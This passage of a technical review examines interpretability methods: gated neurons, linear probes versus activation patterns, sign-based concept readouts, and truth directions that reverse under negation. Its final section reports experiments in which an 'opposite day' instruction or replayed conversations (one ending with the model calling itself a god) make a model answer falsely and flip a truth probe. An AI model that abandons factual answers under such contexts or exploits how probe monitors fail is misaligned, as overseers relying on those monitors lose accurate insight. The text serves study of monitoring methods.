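| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
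| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance on TSE, which concentrates on a few constructions such as subject-verb agreement. Their accuracy fell much less on the broader BLiMP test. In Llama, the Wasserstein change made determiners, auxiliaries and punctuation especially hard to predict relative to the matched control, but not nouns or main verbs. Early layers were the most sensitive.

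On eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the pattern reversed in two of the models. The Wasserstein change lowered average accuracy by about 4 points in Llama and 1 in Mistral, while the matched control lowered it by about 11 and 8. Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative pre-activations of Wasserstein neurons are particularly important for grammar. The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The Wasserstein change lowered its grammar scores more than the control did, but it also lowered accuracy on the eight tests slightly more, by about 2.0 points compared with about 1.7.

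One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an older model with ordinary GELU neurons, suggests a mechanism. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs to which neuron 5176 gave very different pre-activations, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most widely separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. Because GELU's output rises back towards zero for very negative inputs, later layers receive different values for pre-activations of −1 and −4, whereas ReLU would turn both into zero. Such pairs were less common in Llama, where the most separated inputs usually had pre-activations of opposite sign.

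In another experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs without changing their size. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, far more than setting the outputs to zero did. They take this as evidence that the sign itself carries information. But reversing a value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, so the two changes differ in size as well as sign. Setting negative pre-activations to zero can also shift a neuron's average contribution, and part of the harm may come from that shift. Replacing the negative outputs with their average would help separate the loss of information from the change in average.

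### Whether two directions are enough

Giving each gated neuron one direction per sign explains how a single unit can have two clear meanings. But the neuron still multiplies, so it fails the additivity test for features that affect g and u separately. Suppose feature A raises g by 4 and feature B raises u by 4.

Two latents with thresholds can imitate much of the neuron's response to A and B. Let the plus latent be 4·ReLU(g + u − 4) and the minus latent be 4·ReLU(g − u − 4), and subtract the second from the first:

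| Input | g | u | Neuron's activation | Plus latent | Minus latent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 15.7 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| A and the reverse of B | 4 | −4 | −15.7 | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| A at double strength | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| B at double strength | 0 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The first four rows match well. When A has double strength, the total is still right, but only because two active latents cancel while the neuron is inactive. When B has double strength, the total is wrong. The approximation is best when g and u are similar in size, as they should be when a double-checking neuron's concept is present. It is less suitable for conditional enrichment, where the gate and the quantity it controls can vary separately. Those neurons are better described by one signed feature that the gate turns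 on and off.

The two directions also leave out the effects that Kong and colleagues found, because those effects depend on small activations with a negative pre-activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski discarded most small activations and still got a lower output divergence than with transcoders. The two results are compatible because a divergence lower than a transcoder's can still be large enough to affect grammar, and the trained linear map may have corrected for some of what was discarded.

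Even where one direction predicts a neuron's activation well, it may need several labels. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the many directions they found within each gate vector by having a language model write texts that matched each direction's description and texts that did not. Depending on the model and layer, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the non-matching texts for 46 to 71% of the descriptions, compared with 17 to 25% for a random baseline. A gate vector is a single direction but can overlap with the directions of many concepts, any of which can raise g.

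## Linear probes and codes spread over many units

A gated neuron's weight vectors are fixed parts of the network, whereas researchers fit a linear probe's weight vector themselves to read a named concept from all the units in a layer. A unit can have a large weight in the probe even if it carries no information about the concept, so the weights don't reliably identify the units that do.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

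To train a probe for toxic text, a researcher collects toxic and harmless texts, runs the network on each, and records the activation vector h at one layer, often at the last token. The probe calculates v·h + b and classifies a text as toxic if the result is positive. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers usually choose v and b with logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, often with a penalty on large weights. The support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. A quicker method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average toxic activation and uses the difference as v.

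A probe's accuracy on its training examples is weak evidence that a concept is linearly readable, because a layer has so many units. With 2,304 units, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of 2,305 examples, even with random labels. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, at least for similar texts. But a probe can also be accurate by relying on something that tends to accompany the concept.

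In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity probe on toxic sentences paired with harmless rewrites, so that the topic could not reveal the label. Their sentiment probe, trained on film reviews, reached 80% accuracy in Gemma 2 2B. Yet one of the internal features that best predicted the probe's score was active in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews. It seems to detect the style of a film review rather than whether the review is positive or negative.

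Even a probe that avoids such shortcuts shows only that a feature is readable, and Shi and colleagues rank successful probes near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features.

### Why readout weights mislabel units

Suppose that z is the concept, n is an unrelated feature, and a layer has two units:

unit 1 = z + n
unit 2 = n

A probe can recover z exactly by calculating unit 1 − unit 2. Unit 2 carries no information about z, but it gets a weight of −1, as large in magnitude as unit 1's, because the probe uses it only to remove n from unit 1. Someone who labelled the units from these weights would wrongly conclude that unit 2 falls when z is present.

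In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give the same example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat as the unrelated signal. They conclude that two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the two channels contains the signal of interest.

A linear classifier can even give the uninformative channel the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and zero on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 contains no information about the class by itself, but adding it to channel 1 raises the share of cases classified correctly from about 93% to about 99%.

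It is also a mistake to assume that a unit with zero weight doesn't carry z. If unit 1 = z and unit 2 = z + n, the best readout uses unit 1 alone and gives unit 2 a weight of zero, even though unit 2 carries z.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a backward model, which estimates a concept from activations, from a forward model, which describes how activations depend on the concept. A probe is a backward model. To convert its weights w into the activation pattern a of a forward model, they use the formula

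a = Cov(h)·w / Var(w·h)

Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the covariance between one unit and the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. If z and n are independent, with variances of 1 and 4, the correction gives:

| Unit 1, unit 2 | Readout weights | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| z + n, n | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| z, z + n | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the top row, unit 2 has a covariance of 4 with unit 1 and a variance of 4. The weights of 1 and −1 make these cancel, so unit 2's entry is zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the statistical term "suppressor" for inputs like this one, which help a model only by cancelling noise.

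In the earlier example of French texts and questions, the vector for reading out French was (1/3, −1/3), while French's own direction was (2, −1). If the two features are independent, the correction turns the first vector into the second. If they are equally common and have a correlation of 0.5, it gives (2.5, −0.5), because French texts are then more likely to be questions. The general formula, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) sets out, can remove this mixing by correcting several readouts together, but it needs a readout for each correlated concept. Without one, an activation pattern shows which units vary with a concept in a particular dataset, and some of them may vary because of something else.

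*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that, for a yes-or-no concept, the pattern fitted by regression is the difference between the two classes' average activations. Training a probe by the quick method of taking this difference therefore gives the activation pattern directly, whereas logistic regression gives weights that need correcting.

The choice between the weight vector and the pattern also matters when removing a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that projecting out the pattern prevents any linear readout from recovering the concept, but projecting out the weight vector does not. In the first example, removing the weight vector (1, −1) leaves z/2 + n in both units, so another probe can still partly recover z. Removing the pattern (1, 0) leaves only n.

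In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes across 25 tasks. The median cosine between them was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of more than 70 degrees. Each probe was trained five times on overlapping parts of the data. For the least similar pair of versions, the median cosine between weights was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 between patterns. Labels based on weights would therefore depend more on the choice of training examples than labels based on patterns.

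### A concept as a pattern of signs

An activation pattern can spread a concept over thousands of units. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, propose that researchers can read each of these units separately, using only whether its activation is positive or negative. Their preprint calls the method Bag of Dims and applies it mainly to the coordinates of the residual stream. It has five steps:

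1. Run the model on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and record the sign of each unit at a chosen layer.
2. Choose anchor tokens for a concept, such as the names of animals.
3. For each unit, find p, the share of anchors with a positive sign, and q, the share of other tokens with a positive sign.
4. Keep the units for which (1 + |p − q|)/2 is at least 0.75, so that the two shares differ by at least 50 percentage points. The expected sign is positive if p is larger than q and negative if it is smaller.
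5. Score a token by the fraction of these units that have the expected sign.

This agreement score is a linear readout of the signs. Let s be a unit's observed sign and π its expected sign, each +1 or −1. Their product is 1 if they match and −1 if they do not, so (1 + π·s)/2 is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the chosen units gives

agreement = (1 + mean of π·s)/2

Suppose a concept's expected signs are (+, −, +, +) and a token's activations are (0.2, −3, −0.1, 5). Three of the four signs match, so the agreement is 0.75. The formula gives the same answer, because the products of the expected and observed signs are 1, 1, −1 and 1, their mean is 0.5, and (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Each of the k chosen units has a weight of 1/(2k) or −1/(2k), depending on its expected sign, and every other unit has a weight of zero. Only the conversion of activations into signs is nonlinear.

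The weights are also close to an activation pattern. The difference between the anchors' average sign and the other tokens' average sign is 2(p − q), which the method rounds to +1, −1 or 0. A unit like n, which carries no information about the concept, therefore gets zero weight, so the method cannot use it to cancel noise. Nalagatla and colleagues describe the method as training-free. It needs no gradient descent, but in this form it chooses units from labelled examples, as a difference of averages does.

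They also argue that a layer with D units has room for 3ᴰ − 1 features, because each unit's sign in a pattern can be positive, negative or irrelevant. That is the number of possible patterns, but at most D yes-or-no features can combine freely, as with the four-unit code for coloured shapes. In one check, the patterns for different concepts shared about 35% of their units, so a token that belongs to two concepts may be unable to match both patterns fully.

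### Whether the axes are special

To test how much the signs carry, Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every value in the final residual vector with +1 or −1 before the model chose its next token. The table shows how often the result agreed with the model's own prediction on 200 prompts, in percent:

| Model | Top 1, signs only | Top 5, signs only | Top 5, signs of the 800 largest values |
|---|---|---|---|
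| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52 | 80 | 89 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42 | 67 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 93.5 | 93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5 | 55.5 | 75.5 |

Without magnitudes, the models kept 56 to 94% of their top-5 accuracy, but only 37 to 65% of their top-1 accuracy. Using only the 800 largest values improved the top-5 result in three of the four models, so magnitudes carry information about which signs matter. Shuffling the signs among the units reduced top-5 accuracy to zero, so the position of each sign also matters, as it would in almost any vector a model uses.

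These results do not show that the original axes have any special role. If a vector's values follow a normal distribution, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original. This holds in any basis where the values are normally distributed, which includes most randomly rotated bases when the vector is large. A useful control would rotate the residual vector and the output weights together, take the signs in the new coordinates and repeat the test. The preprint reports no test in a rotated basis for either next-token prediction or concept detection. Its tests on untrained models found at most 11 of 175 concepts, which shows only that training creates the structure.

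In the preprint's experiment with small superposition networks, matching signs detected 88 to 100% of the features those networks represented, the same share as projecting onto each feature's true direction. The coordinates of these networks are arbitrary, as the rotated pentagon showed, so signs can identify features even where the axes have no special meaning. In a language model, a group of tokens with similar activation vectors may have consistent signs on many units in any basis, because most coordinates of the group's average are not close to zero. If single-unit scores fell sharply after a rotation, that would be good evidence that the original axes matter.

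### Held-out scores and plain probes

In the main experiment, the sign patterns detected concepts among single tokens with an average AUC of at least 0.995 in all four models. The preprint does not mention holding out any anchors when building these patterns. In a separate test on 153 concepts in Gemma, each pattern was built from 80% of the anchors and scored on the rest. The average AUC was 0.990, so overfitting explains little of the result. A typical pattern in this test used 41 units, compared with about five for random sets of tokens.

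The method can also find concepts without labels, by grouping tokens with similar signs. It found between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts per catalogue, depending on the model and layer. To validate them, Nalagatla and colleagues built a pattern from half of each group and used it to detect the other half, with an AUC of at least 0.985. This test is weaker than the AUC suggests, because the tokens in both halves were grouped together for having similar signs.

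The high scores for labelled concepts may also depend more on the words themselves than on anything the layers compute. Signs taken from the embedding matrix, which stores the token vectors fed into the first layer, gave an AUC of at least 0.995 in every model.

A linear probe usually does slightly better than a weighted count of signs. For toxic prompts, Nalagatla and colleagues fitted both to the same labelled data in eight models. On held-out prompts, the sign count reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 at its best layer, and the probe reached 0.91 to 0.95. The probe was better in seven of the eight models, but the differences were small, so most of the readable information about toxicity remains when the magnitudes are discarded.

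For single tokens in Qwen 3.5-4B, logistic regression had a test AUC of 0.9992, and a small nonlinear network had 0.9987. Logistic regression already combines units and can choose any direction, so its success does not favour individual units over other directions. The result therefore does not support Nalagatla and colleagues' conclusion that combinations of units add nothing useful.

They also describe the probe's weights as aligned with the axes, since the weights had the expected sign for 91 to 98% of the selected units. But a direction with substantial weights on hundreds of units is not aligned with any one axis. The rank correlation between the weights and the units' scores was 0.77 to 0.82, but the signs account for most of it. If half the units have each sign, that level of sign agreement would produce a correlation of 0.62 to 0.72 even if the sizes of the weights were unrelated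 to the scores.

### Signs in running text

Patterns built from isolated tokens still detected their concepts in running text, with an average AUC of 0.82 to 0.96. Across the whole layer, about 58% of units kept the concept's sign, modestly more than the 50% expected from random signs if positive and negative were equally common. According to the preprint, the units that change sign have small activations and fall below the threshold for inclusion in a pattern. Detection can still work because it depends on a minority of units with more stable signs.

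Some of these patterns respond to meaning as well as spelling. When an ambiguous word appeared in two sentences, the pattern scored the one with the matching sense higher in 69 to 83% of cases, depending on the model. "Train" scored 0.93 for "vehicle" in one sentence and 0.45 in another where it meant something else. But "copper" scored lower for "metal" when it meant the metal than when it did not.

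A unit's sign also depends on what counts as zero. For some tests, Nalagatla and colleagues subtract each unit's average activation before taking the sign. In Gemma, averages computed on isolated tokens and on running text gave different signs for 48.5% of units. Using running-text averages noticeably improved document classification when the classifier could use only one or two concepts. A sign pattern therefore keeps its meaning across contexts only if the subtracted average suits those contexts.

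Changing the signs can also affect predictions. When Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs of a concept's units near the end of the model, the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) of related tokens fell by about 5 to 22 on average. The effect appeared only when they flipped about 200 to 500 units, in models with 2,560 to 5,120 residual coordinates. Flipping the same number of random units had a much smaller effect, but those flips probably changed the vector less, because concept units tend to have larger activations.

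A better control flipped units from another concept's pattern, excluding any shared with the target. This lowered the target's logits by no more than 3.5. Another control forced the target's own signs towards their expected values. Most already had those values, so the small effect is weak evidence about whether sign matters more than magnitude. The effect also did not appear for every concept, as flipping the "countries" pattern in Qwen3-32B slightly raised the logits of country names.

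### Readable information and the next token

In Qwen3-32B, the flips affected the logits at layer 60 of 64 but not at layer 48, although the concepts were about equally readable at both layers. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that the layers after 48 rebuild the pattern from earlier context. If so, a failed intervention at one layer does not show that the model never uses the concept.

Palit and colleagues compared readability with use more directly. They replaced the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. For each prompt, they traced which latents contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the logit of the next token. They then removed the latents found only in the probe's graph, only in the logit's graph, or in both, using 50 prompts per concept. Each cell shows the change in the probe's score,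 followed by the share of prompts for which the model's top next token changed:

| Concept (original score) | Probe-only latents removed | Logit-only latents removed | Shared latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.5) | −61.2, 0% | −0.7, 100% | −66.0, 38% |
| Sentiment (28.3) | −40.4, 0% | +0.4, 100% | −27.7, 30% |
| Reasoning (−21.4) | +5.1, 0% | +0.5, 92% | +10.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness (41.9) | −12.0, 25% | 0.0, 100% | −38.9, 67% |

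For toxicity, sentiment and reasoning, removing the probe-only latents changed the score but didn't change the top token for any prompt. The sentiment score went from positive to negative. A large part of what a probe uses to detect a concept can therefore have no effect on the model's top token. For truthfulness, however, removing these latents changed the top token for a quarter of the prompts.

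Palit and colleagues interpret this as a separation between the circuits for internal knowledge and for output. However, the way they selected latents makes some separation likely. Each graph keeps the latents that account for most of the estimated effect on its target, so a latent that appears only in the probe's graph should have little effect on the logit. The experiment confirms that these estimates were roughly right and that many such latents exist. The shared latents are evidence against a complete separation. For toxicity, removing them lowered the probe's score more than removing the probe-only latents did, and changed the token for 38% of the prompts.

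The probes also limit the conclusion. Palit and colleagues traced one vector, the difference between class averages, but measured accuracy with another, which was corrected for the covariance of the activations. The reported accuracies of 80 to 90% in Gemma therefore do not directly apply to the scores in the table. The "reasoning" score was negative on every test prompt, so that row shows weaker evidence that the feature was absent, rather than the loss of a detected feature. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-only latents never changed the top token either. But the truthfulness probe there was only 55% accurate (chance is 50%) and its score barely moved, so the result provides no evidence about information that a probe can read but the model does not use.

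Whether the top token changes is also a narrow measure of behaviour. The probabilities of other tokens may have shifted, and toxicity could affect a reply several words later. The next word of a toxic sentence may not depend on whether the model has detected the toxicity. A stronger test would be to remove the same latents while the model classifies the sentence as toxic or non-toxic.

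## Directions whose meaning reverses with context

Truthfulness was the only concept in those Gemma experiments for which removing the probe-only latents changed the next token. Its direction can also fail the stability test badly. A probe trained on simple factual sentences may classify true sentences as false, and false ones as true, when the sentences contain "not". A long conversation can have the same effect. In these cases the probe's scores still separate true sentences from false ones, so its errors are systematic rather than random.

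### Truth probes and negation

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small nonlinear classifier to recognise true statements from a language model's activations. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth only in its training data.

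Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how three LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. They used short, unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", and recorded the residual stream at the closing punctuation mark. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. Further on, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. Model size had a similar effect on number comparisons, where the false-to-true directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

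Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One is truth, and the other might be how closely the city and country are associated, which correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, although Paris and France are closely associated. The probability of the text behaves similarly. In the 70B model, its correlation with truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. But probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability disagreed, so the truth probes were not merely detecting probability.

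### A second truth direction

Bürger and colleagues turned the two-feature explanation into an explicit model. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. After subtracting the average activation for each topic and polarity, the model is

h = τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only when the statement is affirmative, and negation turns it round to point from true to false. Suppose that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5). A probe trained on affirmative statements by taking the difference between class averages will point along their sum, (1, 1.5):

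| Statement | τ | p | h | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong. In general, its score on a negated statement is

(t_G + t_P)·τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

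This holds whatever the angle between t_G and t_P. On negated statements, the probe reverses if t_P is longer, gives every statement a score of zero if the lengths are equal, and works but with a smaller gap between true and false if t_G is longer. The angle between t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is more than 90 degrees in the first case, exactly 90 in the second and less than 90 in the third, which gives the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw.

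Two directions describe all four statements correctly. The first coordinate of h gives each statement's truth, and the second gives the interaction τ·p. A researcher can avoid t_P without knowing it in advance by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The t_P terms then cancel from the class averages, whose difference is 2·t_G. Consistent with this, Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their negations or opposites improved accuracy on other sets.

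This model always fits a single topic, because it has four vectors (two averages, t_G and t_P) to match four combinations of truth and polarity. The evidence for it is that the same two directions also work on topics left out of the fit. Bürger and colleagues tested this in LLaMA3-8B with six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors. On the omitted topic, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC close to 1 for both polarities. The AUC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning that false negated statements almost always scored higher than true ones.

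They then asked whether other kinds of statement need further directions. Two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the class averages for affirmative and negated statements, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. They found no third direction of comparable size when they added statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements translated into German. After they removed both directions, however, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it failed on other topics unless its training data also included "and" statements.

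One direction for affirmative truth and another for negated truth would span the same plane as t_G and t_P. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because true and false comparisons of numbers separated along t_G but not along t_P, as if the model assigned them no polarity.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses truth directions when it judges statements. They added a truth direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, subtracted it for true ones, and checked whether the model changed its verdict. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the difference between the average activations for true and false city statements scored 0.77 for making false statements look true and 0.90 for making true statements look false. Adding negated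 statements to the training data raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.97. Without negated statements, logistic regression directions scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate.

More varied training data did not always help. Adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements made the probe more accurate on the Spanish set, but reduced the effect of its direction from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, respectively. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

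### Which feature comes first

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer per model, and the relative lengths of the two directions depend on which layer is chosen. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements and had an AUC of about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

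At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used in the closely related LLaMA3-8B, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, and the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements would have a cosine of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional description describes a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

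The product τ·p, written c for association, is an interaction between truth and polarity. It is +1 whenever the city and the country belong together, whatever the sentence asserts about them. Since p² = 1, the equation c = τ·p can also be written as τ = c·p, so truth is equally an interaction between association and polarity. The order across layers suggests that the model represents association first and combines it with "not" later. On this account, the early probe had found a fairly stable association direction that was mislabeled as truth, rather than a truth direction that reversed.

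Models can have a stable direction for polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between negated and affirmative versions of 150 English sentences, then added or subtracted this average while six models translated other sentences. The source sentences were in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Adding the English direction inserted a negation in 48 to 100% of cases, and subtracting it removed one in 77 to 99%, depending on the model and language.

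Combining polarity with a known fact seems to be harder. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37 to 71% of the time. This is a reason not to assume that the models always take "not" into account, but it doesn't show that they lack t_G, because choosing an alternative answer is a different task from judging a statement.

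### Readable XORs

For yes-or-no features, an interaction of this kind is an XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two features is present. Linear probes can also read the XOR of pairs other than truth and polarity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a much broader claim, that a language model that linearly represents two features will tend to represent their XOR linearly as well, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks tried to disprove this claim with experiments described in a January 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, but the results supported it.

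The result is odd because directions for two features don't automatically provide one for their XOR. Let a and b each be 1 or 0. A cut-off of 1.5 on a + b detects "a and b", and a cut-off of 0.5 detects "a or b". No cut-off on any weighted sum of a and b detects the XOR, for the same reason that the linear classifier described earlier could not separate matching from differing variables, so the layer needs a third direction. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs and about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ XORs over sets of any size, so a model can't have a separate direction for each.

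The post discusses a way around this counting argument: XORs may become readable as a by-product of other computation, without the model reserving anything for them. A comment on the post describes how this could happen in an MLP layer. If some neurons help to compute both a and b, they will be closer to saturation when b is present. The layer's output for a will then depend somewhat on b, which is an interaction between the two.

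The by-product explanation is more plausible because, in the result that Shi and colleagues cite, suitable random networks already make every "a and b" readable. Here "readable" has to mean more than a cut-off on a + b. If a linear readout can recover the value of "a and b", as well as a and b themselves, then it can also recover their XOR, because

a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a and b)

The XOR of features a and b can be read out as a + b − 2(a and b), which is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both features are present and 1 when only one is. The readout doubles any error in its estimate of "a and b", so the XOR will be noisier. But an untrained network can have readable XORs, so finding one in a trained model is poor evidence that training put it there or that later parts of the model use it. A fair test would run the same probes on an untrained copy of the model and include pairs of unrelated features, such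 as "French" and "question". The random-network result doesn't establish what happened in Marks's experiments, because the layers of a real model may not meet the conditions it requires.

t_P itself is probably not a by-product. A by-product should usually be weaker than the features that produce it, but t_P explained nearly four times as much variance as t_G at layer 7. Seeing t_P as a by-product depends on assuming that truth is the basic feature. If association is the basic feature, it is not surprising that its direction is strong in early layers.

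Accidental XORs still matter for probes, even if the model never uses them. If a researcher trains a probe for a on data where b never changes, a and its XOR with b carry the same information, apart from a possible change of sign, so the probe will use both. When b changes, the XOR part of the probe reverses. As with t_G and t_P, the probe still works only if the direction for a is longer than the direction for the XOR. Probes often generalise, so the basic directions are presumably longer in many cases, but Marks found no obvious reason why they should be.

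### Reversals during a conversation

A training set of isolated questions holds constant everything that a conversation might change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested probes on the same questions before and after various conversations, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model draft yes-or-no questions and checked by hand that the answers were clear. After each question, they added either "Yes" or "No" as Gemma's reply and recorded the residual stream at that word. They then trained a logistic regression on these recordings to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones.

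To summarise the result, they calculated a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the non-factual one scores −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin, so a negative value means that the order of the scores has reversed, not just that the probe now rates both answers as less factual.

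In a preliminary first experiment, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples of such answers followed. The model followed the instruction, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin on held-out questions also became negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both effects appeared in a second model, Qwen3 14B.

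An obvious explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary training data is also the factual answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, so that it had to label the facts correctly in both. They used this more robust probe in the conversations that followed.

One was an existing conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither of them, and the researchers simply placed them in its context as if it had. The table shows the model's own accuracy next to the sign of the margin:

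| Questions | Context | Model's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Consciousness conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Chakras conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | Chakras conversation | 0% | Negative |

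The refitted probe kept its meaning for general facts but reversed for the subject under discussion. Questions about the model's identity fell in between, with accuracy dropping from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the result for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", where the "factual" answer is open to dispute.

The reversal also appeared when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying someone else's. It was much weaker after stories that were explicitly science fiction, including one about a language model that becomes conscious. The 12B version of Gemma showed a somewhat smaller reversal, and the 4B version showed hardly any. A method that finds a truth direction without labels did no better, and after a conversation it often failed even on general facts.

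### Why the margin became negative

Surviving opposite day does not protect a probe against other reversals. To see why, add two interactions to a truth direction:

h = τ·t_G + τ·k·t_K + τ·m·t_M

Let k be −1 on opposite day and +1 otherwise. Let m be −1 for questions on which a conversation has led the model to argue for the false answer, and +1 for all others. Training on both kinds of day removes t_K from the difference between class averages, just as training on both polarities removed t_P. But m was +1 throughout the training data, so the probe still points along t_G + t_M. Ignoring t_K, its score on the affected questions is τ(|t_G|² − |t_M|²), which reverses sign if t_M is longer than t_G. For the general facts, m is still +1, so the probe still orders them correctly.

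In this account, t_G still encodes truth, and the probe failed because it partly tracked a role or an expected answer. Two other accounts predict the same negative margin. The conversation might have changed what the model represents as true, so that τ has flipped but the direction still encodes truth. Or the model might still represent the truth but along a different direction, so that the old direction now represents something else.

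To distinguish these accounts, one would have to train a new probe on questions about several affected subjects and unaffected ones, then test it on an affected subject left out of training. Training on affected questions alone would not be enough, because even if all the model's represented truth values had flipped, a probe could match the correct labels by pointing the other way. If a single direction gave the right answers for all the subjects, including the one left out, the model would still be representing the facts. The angle between this direction and one fitted across many earlier contexts would then indicate whether the direction representing truth had changed. If no such direction existed, that would favour a change in what the model represents as true, although the model could also store the truth in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

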